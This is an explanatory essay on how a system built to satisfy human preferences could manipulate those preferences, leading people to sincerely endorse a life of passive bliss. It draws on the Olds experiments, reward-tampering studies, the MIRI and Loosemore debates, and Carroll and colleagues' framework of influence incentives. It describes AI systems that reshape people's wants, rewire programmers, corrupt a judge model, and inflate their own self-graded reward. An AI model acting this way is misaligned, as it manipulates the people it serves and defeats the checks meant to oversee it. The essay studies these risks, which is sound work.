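# Preference manipulation as a route to wireheading people

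## Background: wireheading, preferences and what an AI system knows

Wireheading a person means producing pleasure or satisfaction in them directly, in place of the life they wanted. The term goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats worked to send electric current into their own brains. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) safety adopted it because a powerful system built to make people happy might do so most easily by acting on their brains. A common reply is that a capable system would know that people do not want such a life. Even with that knowledge, a system built to satisfy people's preferences could first manipulate those preferences, until people sincerely approve of a life they would once have refused.

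### The electrode experiments

Around 1953 James Olds, a young psychologist at McGill University, tried to place an electrode in a part of a rat's midbrain that controls sleep, but missed. The rat kept returning to the corner of the box where Olds had given it a mild shock. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints Olds's description of what followed. Olds withheld food from the rat for 24 hours, then put it on a T-shaped platform with mash in both arms and gave it a dose of current when it was halfway down the right one. The rat learned to go to the halfway point and stopped there every time without going on to the food. Olds and Milner (1954) reported the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*.

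*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the next step, in which rats gave themselves the current by pressing a pedal, for at most half a second per press. When the pedal did nothing, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because it was in the way, and at most five times an hour after that. With an electrode in the most effective place, they pressed it up to 7,000 times an hour. One animal kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the current, and tolerated more pain to get it than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would tolerate to get food. But animals with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down a good deal when they could have the current all day.

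Retellings tend to keep the most extreme version. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) describes rats preferring stimulation to food "to the point of starvation". In Larry Niven's science fiction, which from 1969 gave the name "wirehead" to a person with a pleasure implant, most wireheads die because they neglect their basic needs.

The rats may not have felt pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, distinguish "wanting", the drive to get something, from "liking", the enjoyment of it, and argue that most of the famous electrodes caused wanting without much liking. In one experiment they review, stimulation made rats eat at least four times as much as normal, but the animals' facial reactions to sugar showed no extra enjoyment and sometimes showed disgust. Berridge and Kringelbach also found no record that B-19, a psychiatric patient who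 avidly pressed a button to stimulate his brain in the early 1970s or before, said that it felt good. They leave open that some electrodes do cause pleasure. An AI system that judges people's satisfaction by what they keep coming back to could score very well by producing craving.

### Two meanings in AI

In AI, "wireheading" has two easily confused uses, both of which depend on the idea of reward. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. After the program acts, it receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to receive higher numbers. The number comes from a reward function, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines as an object that converts information about the state of the world into a real number for the system to maximise.

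A system wireheads itself when it raises its reward by interfering with whatever produces that reward. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's thought experiment about a "delusion box", a device that lets a program alter its own observations. A program that maximises reward will use the box once it is confident the box exists, because the box guarantees the top reward and honest work does not. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) reports a small real case. Two language models did a task and then graded their own answers, and in one condition the grade served as the reward. When the task was to summarise news articles in one sentence, the reward of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. Accuracy reached about 0.20 when an outside measure set the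 reward.

The other use concerns people. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI risk, compares wireheading to reaching into an agent's head and turning up a counter that registers how satisfied the agent is. A system that wireheads people turns up the counters in their heads rather than its own, and it may be doing its assigned job without cheating.

That difference determines which remedies can work. Africa and Ting recommend designs in which a system cannot control its own reward signal. But even if engineers managed this perfectly and gave the system an accurate, tamper-proof measure of human happiness, stimulating brains would still raise the measure, because it would raise happiness itself. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* makes a related distinction between agents whose only goal is reward, which may hijack it, and agents whose goals refer to states of the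 world. An agent with goals about the world would gain nothing from a delusion box, but it may have reason to alter human brains if its goal refers to a state of those brains. Preference manipulation therefore belongs with the wireheading of people, and this section does not discuss self-deceiving machines further.

### The system that maximises happiness

The best-known version of the scenario comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, last updated in 2013. It describes a machine far more intelligent than any human, programmed to maximise human happiness. Such a machine might find it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build and run a world that satisfies their complicated present wishes. In 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus described a similar scenario in the *New Yorker*, with an intravenous dopamine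 drip in place of the jars. Both are cases of naive wireheading, in which the system wireheads people against their present wishes. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, quotes both passages and objects that a machine clever enough to be unstoppable could hardly believe that this was benevolent.

A system's *objective* is the quantity that its training or design makes it pursue. In reinforcement learning, the objective is usually a sum of rewards over time. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation, and training is a search for a policy that earns a high total reward. The *horizon* is the number of future steps over which the system adds up reward.

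The horizon can change which policy is best. Suppose a household system earns a daily reward equal to its owner's reported happiness, from 0 to 10. Ordinary good service keeps the owner at 7. The alternative is a five-day procedure on the owner's brain. The owner reports 2 each day during the procedure and 10 every day afterward.

| Horizon | Good service | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 35 | 10 |
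| 10 days | 70 | 60 |
| 14 days | 98 | 100 |
| 20 days | 140 | 160 |

The procedure has the higher total if the horizon is fourteen days or longer. Many designs have no fixed horizon and instead use a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that shrinks each later reward. With γ = 0.9, ten points tomorrow count as nine today. If the days continue forever, the procedure has the higher total when 2 + 8γ⁵ > 7, which requires γ above roughly 0.91, so only a far-sighted system picks it. Neither calculation includes whether the owner agreed to the procedure.

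More knowledge would not change these sums. A system's *value knowledge* is its stock of accurate beliefs about what people want and reject, which is separate from its objective. A chess program could have a complete record of how much its opponent hates losing and still play the winning move, because its score doesn't include the opponent's feelings. MIRI calls this feature "literalness", meaning that the machine decides by the mechanisms it has, whatever its designers hoped for. So the household system might predict, correctly and in detail, that the procedure would horrify its owner. But if its objective is reported happiness, the horror would affect its decision only by lowering the scores for five days.

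### From happiness to preferences

The obvious repair is to put what people want into the objective itself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made the most influential case for doing so. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. Russell argues that outside the laboratory people have very little chance of writing the objective down completely and correctly, and that a capable machine will pursue a faulty one just as hard, including by resisting interference. His example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Its designers usually set it to maximise clicks or something close to clicks, and Russell argues that it will learn to make users more predictable in what they click. "Maximise happiness"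 is a similarly simple instruction, but philosophers have never agreed on what would fulfil it.

Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* proposes three principles to replace the standard model, and the essay restates them:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

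Under this plan, nobody has to write out the machine's objective. The machine works for a *principal*, the person or people whose preferences it should serve, and it learns those preferences from what the principal does. Because it might be wrong about them, it has a reason to defer to the principal and let itself be switched off. Russell and colleagues derive this result in a mathematical framework called assistance games.

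Preferences also cover much more than happiness. A parent can want their children to actually be well, not just to feel sure that they are. The philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that supplies any experience its user likes, illustrates the difference. Tomasik (2014) considers a version that would make people believe that they, their families and the world were all perfectly happy, and uses a weighted sum to explain why people usually refuse it. A parent's goals might be 1 × own happiness + 0.5 × the first child's happiness + 0.5 × the second child's. The machine makes the parent happier but deprives the children of the parent's help, so the total can fall when judged by the parent's current goals. An objective based on preferences counts that loss, which one based on happiness reports would miss.

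### What current models know about human values

When MIRI wrote its scenario, a machine with a detailed grasp of human values was hypothetical. Language models now have a good deal of that grasp. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used ratings from 555 people in the United States of how appropriate various acts are in various places, such as whistling in an elevator or crying on a bus. The ratings covered 555 such combinations and ran from 0 to 9. The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to predict the average rating of each combination. Its predictions accounted for 89% of the variation and were closer to the averages than any single participant's ratings. Of three models released later in 2025, even the least accurate came closer to the averages than 96% of the participants.

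The comparison somewhat favors the models, since they had to guess the average while the participants only gave their own opinions. The models also made some odd mistakes, and tended to make the same ones. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73 on the ten-point scale, where the human average was 6.43. The 555 items also concerned manners rather than what makes a life worth living, and none concerned permanent bliss. Still, people's reluctance to enter an experience machine is a standard example in philosophy, so a model that can predict how people rate whistling in an elevator should be able to report it.

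Studies of models' own verdicts, rather than their predictions of other people's, have less consistent results. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models come closer to human preferences in a set of moral dilemmas. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short moral stories that a representative sample of Americans had already judged, and found the reverse. Within each company's range, the larger and more capable models were further from the human baseline. This does little to weaken the evidence that models know human values, because a model can know what most people think and still answer differently. But it does suggest that a model's verdicts can differ from what it knows about people's values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that the average pattern of values across ten leading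 models resembled that of 47 human participants, but that for both models and people, the values they endorsed only weakly predicted their decisions in concrete situations.

Knowing what people value does not guarantee that a system will act accordingly. That knowledge looks like a much stronger safeguard when combined with Russell's first principle, which makes satisfying human preferences the system's objective. If such a system knew that people do not want to spend their lives in jars, it would predict that putting them there would leave most of their preferences unsatisfied, and it would rate the plan poorly. It would reject the dopamine drip for the same reason. Naive wireheading therefore seems to require either an objective that leaves out human preferences or a system that does not know what they are.

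But this reasoning treats preferences as fixed, and they are not. MIRI's FAQ gives the example of a machine with the objective of satisfying desires, which could rewire people so that sitting in jars satisfies them. Tomasik observes that people connected to the experience machine against their will would not be troubled afterwards, given their new beliefs. One of the unsolved problems Russell lists for his own approach is how to keep AI systems from changing human preferences to make them easier to satisfy. All three remarks depend on a distinction that the principles leave open, between the principal's *current preferences*, held before the system has influenced them, and their *reshaped preferences*, held afterwards. A system may know that its principal would refuse a life of passive bliss today, and also know how to bring the principal to *endorse* that life (sincerely approve of it) by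 next year. This raises the question of whether knowing that people would refuse the jars is enough to stop a system that can change what they want.

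## The argument, premise by premise

A system that knows people would refuse the jars will still have reason to change what they want if five things are true:

1. Its objective scores outcomes by preferences that its own actions can affect.
2. It is able to change those preferences.
3. Preferences for passive bliss are cheaper to satisfy than the preferences people have now.
4. The gain from satisfying the cheaper preferences outweighs the cost of bringing the change about.
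5. Nothing in the objective counts the change itself as a loss large enough to cancel that gain.

If all five premises hold and the system follows whichever policy scores highest, it will change people's preferences and then satisfy the new ones. The objective then creates an *influence incentive*, meaning that every best policy changes the principal's preferences.

The argument comes down to one inequality. Let S be the highest total score the system can earn over its horizon while leaving people's preferences alone, and let B be the total it can earn by satisfying preferences that it has reshaped. Let C be the cost of the change, such as the work it takes and the distress it causes while it is going on. Let L be any further loss that the objective attaches to the change itself. The system does better by changing people when

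B − C − L > S.

Premises 1 and 2 make B available. Premise 3 makes B larger than S, premise 4 makes the difference larger than C, and premise 5 keeps L smaller than what remains after subtracting C.

### What each premise requires

Premise 1 is that the objective scores outcomes by preferences the system can affect. Whether that is true depends on how the designers write the objective. "Satisfy people's preferences" is ambiguous on its own. It could mean scoring each year by what people want in that year, in which case the system can raise its score by influencing what they want. It could also mean scoring every year by what people wanted before the system started, in which case influencing them would not raise its score.

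Requiring a machine to actually satisfy people's desires, rather than just make them believe their desires are satisfied, does not stop it from manipulating their preferences. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm assume this requirement. They still think the machine could probably score higher by rewiring people to be fully satisfied lying quietly on the ground than by running a planet-wide utopia for their present preferences. The rewired people would want only to lie on the ground and would be doing so, so they would have no false belief for the objective to penalise.

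Muehlhauser and Helm mention nanotechnology, drugs and neurosurgery as means of changing people (premise 2). Schools, friends and advertisers also change what people want all the time. But no school or advertiser has made a whole population welcome a lifetime of passivity, so the premise is much easier to believe for small changes than for this extreme one.

Muehlhauser and Helm give two reasons why present preferences are hard to satisfy (premise 3). First, a person's preferences are often incoherent. Somebody might prefer a city job to a country job, a country job to travelling, and travelling to the city job, so whichever they get, they would prefer another. Second, different people's preferences conflict, as when two candidates both want to win the same election. A machine could remove both problems by giving everyone the same simple desire. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom they quote,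 warned against letting an advanced AI fulfil people's values by altering those values.

Passive bliss is a plausible candidate for that simple desire because it depends on little outside a person's own body. But the argument would also work with any other desire that was as easy to satisfy, including one that brought no pleasure.

The claim that bliss is easier to produce also assumes a way to compare a person's satisfaction before and after the change. Suppose a woman has a hundred desires, of which a good system can fulfil eighty, and rewiring would leave her with a single desire that the system can always fulfil. Rewiring would raise the share of her desires that are fulfilled from 80% to 100%, but lower the number from eighty to one. Scoring by number would still not protect her from manipulation, because the system could give her a thousand new desires that are already fulfilled, such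 as wishes for particular stars to exist. The choice of measure therefore affects how the system would change her more than whether it would.

The losses from the change (premise 4) include people's distress, the resources the system spends, and the risk that people notice and switch it off. Most of these losses occur once and the gain recurs, so a long horizon favours the change, as in the household example. A system that people can easily stop might never gain enough to make up for them.

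Premise 5 concerns a loss that would still count after people stopped objecting, such as a fixed penalty for each preference the system alters. The premise holds unless the designers include such a loss and make it large enough. People's distress during the change is part of C, not a loss of this kind, because it ends when they stop objecting.

### What knowing people's values adds

None of the five premises requires the system to be mistaken about what people want. Premises 1 and 5 describe the objective, which stays the same however much the system learns. The other three concern its power over people, how hard it is to satisfy them, and how hard it is to change them. All three may be true of a system that knows people's values very well. Such a system would also know what people's preferences are to begin with and which changes they would resist.

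An accurate list of a voter's opinions helps a canvasser who wants a candidate to represent that voter. It is just as useful to a canvasser who wants to change the voter's mind, because it shows which subjects to raise first and which to avoid.

Suppose the household system has learned that its owner loves her friends, hates needles and distrusts sudden changes. It will predict that forcing her onto a drip tomorrow would cause weeks of misery and probably a call to the manufacturer. It may also predict that she would hardly resist better entertainment, fewer obligations and a gradual decline in her social life. This knowledge makes the forced drip score badly, but it makes the gradual plan easier to carry out. Knowledge of a person's values can therefore lower C and make premise 4 easier to meet.

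A system could undermine the argument by learning that people's deepest preferences hardly change under any pressure it can apply. But that would be a finding about how malleable people are, and the system could as easily learn that those preferences are easy to change.

### The rewired programmers

The published debate began with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who imagined a superintelligent machine whose motivation depends on a neural network trained to recognise human smiles. He suggested that it might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Bill Hibbard objected in 2006 that this example assumes a machine clever enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one.

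Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, answered that people who find this objection obvious are imagining a ghost in the machine that reviews its own code and sets aside whatever its programmers got wrong. He agreed that code that checks the machine's goals against the programmers' intentions would be an extremely good idea. But he pointed out that a goal such as maximising the programmers' satisfaction with the code might be best met by rewiring their brains. This is a small example of the argument, because the machine is scored on an attitude that it can alter, and a rewired programmer is easier to please than an ordinary one. The machine would also need to understand its programmers very well to carry out the plan.

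Loosemore found this passage odd in 2014. He asked why a machine that has to check with the programmers before it acts would rewire their brains before checking. He suspected Yudkowsky of assuming that an efficient route to the goal excuses the machine from all its other instructions.

The question is a good one, but it applies to a machine that needs the programmers' permission to act. That machine would have to ask before rewiring them, and they would refuse. Yudkowsky's sentence describes a machine that maximises satisfaction. It needs no special attachment to efficiency to rewire the programmers, because rewiring makes them more satisfied and it is scored only on their satisfaction. Loosemore is right that designers could build the machine that needs permission. If they did, the permission rule would protect the programmers, and the machine's intelligence would matter only for following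 that rule properly.

In Loosemore's main argument, a superintelligent machine would know that its concepts fit the world only loosely, that new information can overturn its beliefs, and that limited resources force it to cut its searches short. When its programmers tell it that the dopamine drip results from a design error, it should consider that they may be right. The scenario works, he argues, only if the machine answers "I don't care". He thinks this answer requires a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", which no coherent system could hold while knowing these limits.

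But a machine could doubt all its beliefs and still give that answer. Its prediction that the drip will make people happy might be false, and it should consider evidence about that. The programmers, however, are objecting that they meant to give it a different objective. The machine can agree with them completely, but its behaviour will change only if its objective refers to what they meant. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a discussion of Loosemore's essay, presents this as a dilemma. If the designers have not made people's reactions an external conscience for the machine, people's dissatisfaction does not matter to it. If they have, but the machine can exploit the arrangement, the conscience is not very binding. One way to exploit it is to change what people want.

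### Choice engineering

In an online forum discussion of Loosemore's essay, a commenter proposed a version of the scenario without force. Buddhist monks can be happy meditating in a monastery, and an AI might offer them a state that resembles the drip. A clever enough machine could then use "choice engineering" to make everyone else aspire to the same state.

Loosemore did not object to monks asking for such a thing. He argued that other people would refuse if the machine asked beforehand whether it could use choice engineering on them, and that the checking code would then stop it. He also said that the claim about the machine's persuasive power was guesswork.

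The commenter replied that people readily consent to tasty food, and then to food that tastes slightly better, so a machine could lead them step by step to wireheading with their consent each time. The commenter added that asking beforehand might be impossible, because past some level of complexity people would not understand what the machine was asking them to approve. The commenter then said that the debate concerned an essentially all-powerful machine. Loosemore compared this to an appeal to magic, and asked why, if the machine can do anything, people shouldn't just tell it to travel back in time and perfect its own design.

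Loosemore's doubt about persuasive power is an objection to premise 2, and when he wrote there was little evidence either way. The doubt is reasonable when the machine has to convert a whole species, but it has less force against the food example, in which the machine never has to win a large concession from anyone.

His point about refusal holds only if the machine's objective gives the refusal some weight and the machine recognises what it is doing as the thing people refused. Loosemore told another participant that his preferred kind of AI would automatically classify psychological manipulation as force, because the concept of manipulation involves features such as intentional deception. That would catch a machine that lies, but the series of better and better meals involves no lie, and nobody is forced to eat. A rule requiring consent beforehand would have to specify whether consent to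 each meal counts as consent to the final one.

### From Bensinger's genie to GPT-4

Loosemore argued his case online before the 2014 paper, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered an early version in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Bensinger imagines summoning a superintelligence and wishing for one's values to be fulfilled, with disastrous results. The wish goes wrong because the genie does not care what the wisher meant, although it could understand the wish and grant it, and bore the wisher no malice.

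Bensinger expects this mainly because programmers have to write a machine's objective before it is clever enough to understand human values. They write the first, simple version, which then improves itself, so its later understanding can't help them write the objective. By the time the machine can recognize a mistake in the objective, it is already pursuing it. The programmers could instruct it to adopt better values once it understands them, but they would have to code that instruction too, and could make the same mistakes.

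Unlike the genie in Bensinger's case, a system that maximises preference satisfaction does care about people's preferences, in that it works to satisfy them. But it doesn't care whether those preferences change. Designers could therefore make the genie care about satisfying people and still end up with the jars.

Ten years later, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) acknowledged that MIRI's researchers never expected advanced AI to be ignorant of human values. But he found that they had expected serious difficulty with an intermediate task he calls value identification, which is producing an explicit function that people can consult and that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. A machine might understand human values without providing such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. Barnett argued that GPT-4 came close to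 providing one, since anybody could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer.

Barnett supports his reading of the history with a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, also of MIRI. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett does not expect language models to fail like this, because they generally do what a person intends, not only what the person literally asked. When he later restated his view, he put most weight on this observation about behaviour. He never claimed that GPT-4 cares about maximising human value. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* summarises a related point from Garfinkel. Engineers already train machines to do things that nobody can specify precisely, such as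 recognising faces or flying helicopters, so the subtlety of human preferences may not be a special obstacle.

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had mistaken the subject. He had always thought it would be straightforward to get human values into a machine's predictions but hard to get them into its preferences. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Another critic pointed out that "phone a random person and ask what is good" is also a very short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. A defender of Barnett answered that the person would be slower than the machine and lack the context, while designers could build a language model into the machine's own reasoning. Others asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts what people prefer and does not, in some functional sense, prefer it too.

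Barnett seems right that a usable judge of outcomes is worth having, and premise 5 shows where it could help. Suppose engineers describe a future full of contented people in jars and ask a language model how satisfied those people are. The accurate answer is "completely". If the engineers instead ask whether it would be good to turn today's people into those people, a model with ordinary moral sense will answer no. The model has the same knowledge of values in both cases, but only the second question produces a score that counts the change as a loss.

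Even then, the larger system has to act on the judge's answer, and it must not be able to get a more favourable one by corrupting the judge. One participant imagined a smarter AI optimising for a language model's approval, and expected it to end up filling the Earth with a meaningless string of text that the model happened to rate highly. The language model here has the same role as the programmers in Yudkowsky's scenario.

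### The wish not to be changed

Critics of the argument can appeal to *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how they may be changed. This is a better reply than appealing to the machine's cleverness. People want friendship, work and comfort, but most would also hate for a machine to quietly remake them to love a jar, and many would count that as worse than a lifetime of ordinary disappointment. A system that ignored this preference would be leaving out one of the strongest people have. On this view, the jar outcome follows only if the system considers some of people's preferences and ignores others, and a system that acted on everything it knew would not change them this way.

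This reply is correct about what people want, but whether it stops the system depends on how the objective counts the meta-preference. If the system counts it like hunger, as something that makes a person's situation worse for as long as they feel it, then a strong meta-preference makes the transition more distressing, and that distress counts against the plan. Once the system has removed the meta-preference, nothing counts against the plan any longer, because the people in the jars have new meta-preferences and are glad that the machine changed them.

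Alternatively, the system might treat the present refusal as a judgment about the future that stays in force after the person stops making it. People treat promises and wills this way. If a man leaves his house to his sister, his wish can be respected or violated after his death, when he no longer has any feelings about it. Under this objective, each year a rewired person spends in a jar violates what they wanted before the rewiring, and their new contentment cannot cancel the loss. L is then large and premise 5 is false.

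A critic could answer that people want their refusal to count in this lasting way, and that a system with full knowledge of their values would know this. But the system could count that preference, too, only for as long as people hold it. Further preferences about how to count preferences don't help, because the system can remove them along with the rest. The objective has to give people's present values authority over the change. Once it does, the system's knowledge protects them, because it can recognise forms of manipulation that no programmer thought to list.

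### Systems that act on what they understand

The argument also assumes a system that picks whichever policy earns the highest score, and language models do not obviously work like that. Loosemore objected that the frightening scenarios all involve a logical machine with an explicit formula for its goals. He proposed an alternative called swarm relaxation, in which many weak constraints act together and no single statement of the goal can ruin everything. He argued in 2014 that there were no working general intelligences of the logical type, while the roughly seven billion humans were all examples of the other type. Language models are neural networks, which he considered closer to swarm relaxation, and nobody writes an explicit formula for human happiness into them.

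A language model trained to act on its understanding of values will normally take a request to make somebody happier as a friend would. It suggests a walk or a call to a sister, because that is what people mean. It does not calculate which possible future contains the most satisfaction. Premise 1 is therefore false for such a model, since no satisfaction score determines what it does. The model's knowledge that people hate manipulation affects its decisions, so more knowledge could make it safer. This is a substantial point in favour of Loosemore and Barnett. A participant in the forum discussion of Barnett's essay accepted that current models care about people's preferences in this sense, but thought the difficulty was making that care robust. It would have to generalise correctly, without turning into the pursuit of human approval, and survive much stronger optimisation.

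Such optimisation can come from training. The five premises can hold for the process that shaped a model even if they fail for the way the model chooses its words. Suppose a company adjusts its model towards whatever behaviour earns the best ratings from users. The adjustments reinforce behaviour that raises ratings, whether it serves users well or makes them easier to please, and regardless of what the model understands about values. A user who rates the model after months of conversation is using preferences that the model has had time to influence.

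## Which preferences the objective counts, and when

A company that trains a model on its users' ratings has to decide when to ask for them. If it asks after every reply, people rate each reply by what they want at that moment, but if it asks once, after a year of use, they rate the whole year by what they want at the end. This choice can determine whether the system gains by changing what its users want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical framework for working out when a system has this incentive.

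### A model in which preferences can change

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that never changes. In this model, the system's actions can therefore change the world but not what people want from it.

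Carroll and colleagues use a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) instead. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world.
- Θ, the person's possible *cognitive states*. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A, the actions the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, in world state s and cognitive state θ, leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′.
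- R(θ; s, a, s′), the reward that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

Because T covers the person as well as the world, the system's actions can change what the person wants. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which can assign rewards to steps the person would live through in a different cognitive state. For example, someone can be appalled now by a life they would enjoy once their preferences had changed.

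Suppose that in each period a system gives a person either an active life or passive bliss. The person's ratings depend on which preferences they hold:

| | Active life | Bliss |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5 | −10 |
| Reshaped preferences | 2 | 10 |

One period of bliss permanently replaces the current preferences with the reshaped ones. The system knows all of this, including the −10.

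A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal according to every reward function the person could come to have. The bliss example is ambiguous because no policy is best under both the current and the reshaped preferences. Under the current preferences, a permanently active life scores 5H over H periods and permanent bliss scores −10H. Under the reshaped preferences, the active life scores 2H and bliss scores 10H.

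To define influence, Carroll and colleagues need something to compare the system's effects with. They use the *inaction baseline*, which is how the person's cognitive state would develop if the system did nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states they pass through. In these terms, an influence incentive means that, for every optimal policy π*,

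P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction).

There is no influence incentive if even one optimal policy leaves the person alone. The definition covers policies that change people as a side effect as well as those that earn their reward by changing them. Earlier research used a narrower notion, the instrumental control incentive, which exists only if the system could score higher by controlling the person's preferences directly.

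### Real-time reward and final reward

The framework does not specify which cognitive state should supply the rating for each step. Under *real-time reward*, the rating comes from the preferences the person holds at that step:

Σ R(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

Under *final reward*, the preferences the person holds at the end supply the ratings for every step:

Σ R(θ_H; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

Both sums run from t = 0 to t = H − 1, and the formulas differ only in the subscript on θ. Real-time reward is plausible because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it, but final reward is plausible too, since people often judge more wisely in hindsight.

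In the bliss example, leaving the person alone scores 5H under both objectives. Under real-time reward, reshaping the person scores −10 in the first period, when they still have their original preferences, and 10 in each of the other H − 1 periods. The total is 10H − 20, which is more than 5H when H is at least 5. When H is 4, the two plans tie, so leaving the person alone is still optimal and there is no influence incentive.

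Final reward evaluates all H periods, including the first, using the person's reshaped preferences. Reshaping therefore scores 10H, which is the highest score at every horizon. The −10 is not counted because the person no longer holds the preferences that produced it when the evaluation takes place.

| Horizon | Leave the person alone | Reshape, real-time reward | Reshape, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
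| 1 | 5 | −10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 25 | 30 | 50 |
| 10 | 50 | 80 | 100 |

Under real-time reward, the system counts the person's dislike of bliss in full, but a stronger dislike would only delay the point at which reshaping their preferences yields more total reward. If the current preferences rated bliss at −100, that point would come at 23 periods. At −1,000 it would come at 203, which is less than seven months if a period is a day.

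In Carroll and colleagues' own example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. With his natural preferences, Bob rates doing nothing at 10 and the conspiracy theories at −100. After one exposure he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates the theories at 100 and doing nothing at −100. Under real-time reward, showing him the theories at every one of H steps scores 100H − 200, while doing nothing scores 10H, so showing the theories scores higher at any horizon longer than two steps. Under final reward it scores higher even at a horizon of one step, by 100 to 10. Unlike the person in the bliss example, Bob would return to his natural preferences if the system did nothing for a single step, but the best policy never stops showing him the theories.

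In a more everyday case from the paper, Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the assistant maximises her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is sincerely satisfied. As *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out, an objective that counts only the satisfaction of expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that succeeds in shaping what they want.

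Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods already approximate these objectives. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots on people's judgments, resembles final reward because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. Carroll and colleagues concede that this stretches the idea of preference change when the response is a single reply. The comparison is more convincing when a user rates a whole conversation after it ends.

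### When a long horizon guarantees an incentive

Carroll and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that under real-time reward, a long enough horizon produces an influence incentive in a class of DR-MDPs. These DR-MDPs have a finite number of states and actions, every action has a predictable result, and the person has only two possible cognitive states. The person starts in θ₀ and moves to θ′, permanently, only if the system takes a particular "influence action" in a state it can reach.

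The theorem compares long-run averages. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns from world state s and cognitive state θ as the number of steps grows without limit. Let s₀ be the starting state of the world and s′ the state just after the influence action. The theorem says that if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ′) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

for a positive number ε, where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never change the person, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. In words, if the system can satisfy the changed person better on average than it could ever satisfy the unchanged one, then with enough time every best policy changes them.

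In the proof, the system needs a finite number of steps to reach the influence action, and it can lose only a finite amount of reward on the way. Afterward its average advantage is greater than ε per step, so over a long enough horizon the gains exceed the losses.

In the bliss example, the average after reshaping is 10 and the best average without it is 5. The gap is 5, so the condition holds for any ε below 5. The theorem guarantees that some horizon is long enough, and the earlier sums show that five periods are enough. The person's initial dislike of bliss, the −10, is not part of the condition. However strong it is, it affects only how long the horizon must be.

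The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case because he can return to his natural preferences, though the sums give the same result for him. The theorem also applies only to undiscounted totals. If the system in the bliss example uses a discount factor γ and the periods continue forever, reshaping gives the higher total only when γ is above 0.75.

### Comparing ratings from different versions of a person

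A defender of real-time reward could accept all of this and argue that if the reshaped person really gets 10 from each period and the current person only 5, perhaps the system should reshape them. Carroll and colleagues reply that this defence assumes that the value of a life is the sum of its moments, and that ratings from different versions of a person are on the same scale. Philosophers dispute both assumptions.

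The influence incentive in the bliss example depends partly on how designers turn attitudes into numbers. Suppose the reshaped person used smaller numbers, rating bliss at 5 and an active life at 1. They would still prefer bliss by a wide margin, but reshaping would now score 5H − 15 under real-time reward. That is always less than 5H, so the system would leave the person alone. A critic could fairly say that the figures above assume a particular way of assigning the numbers.

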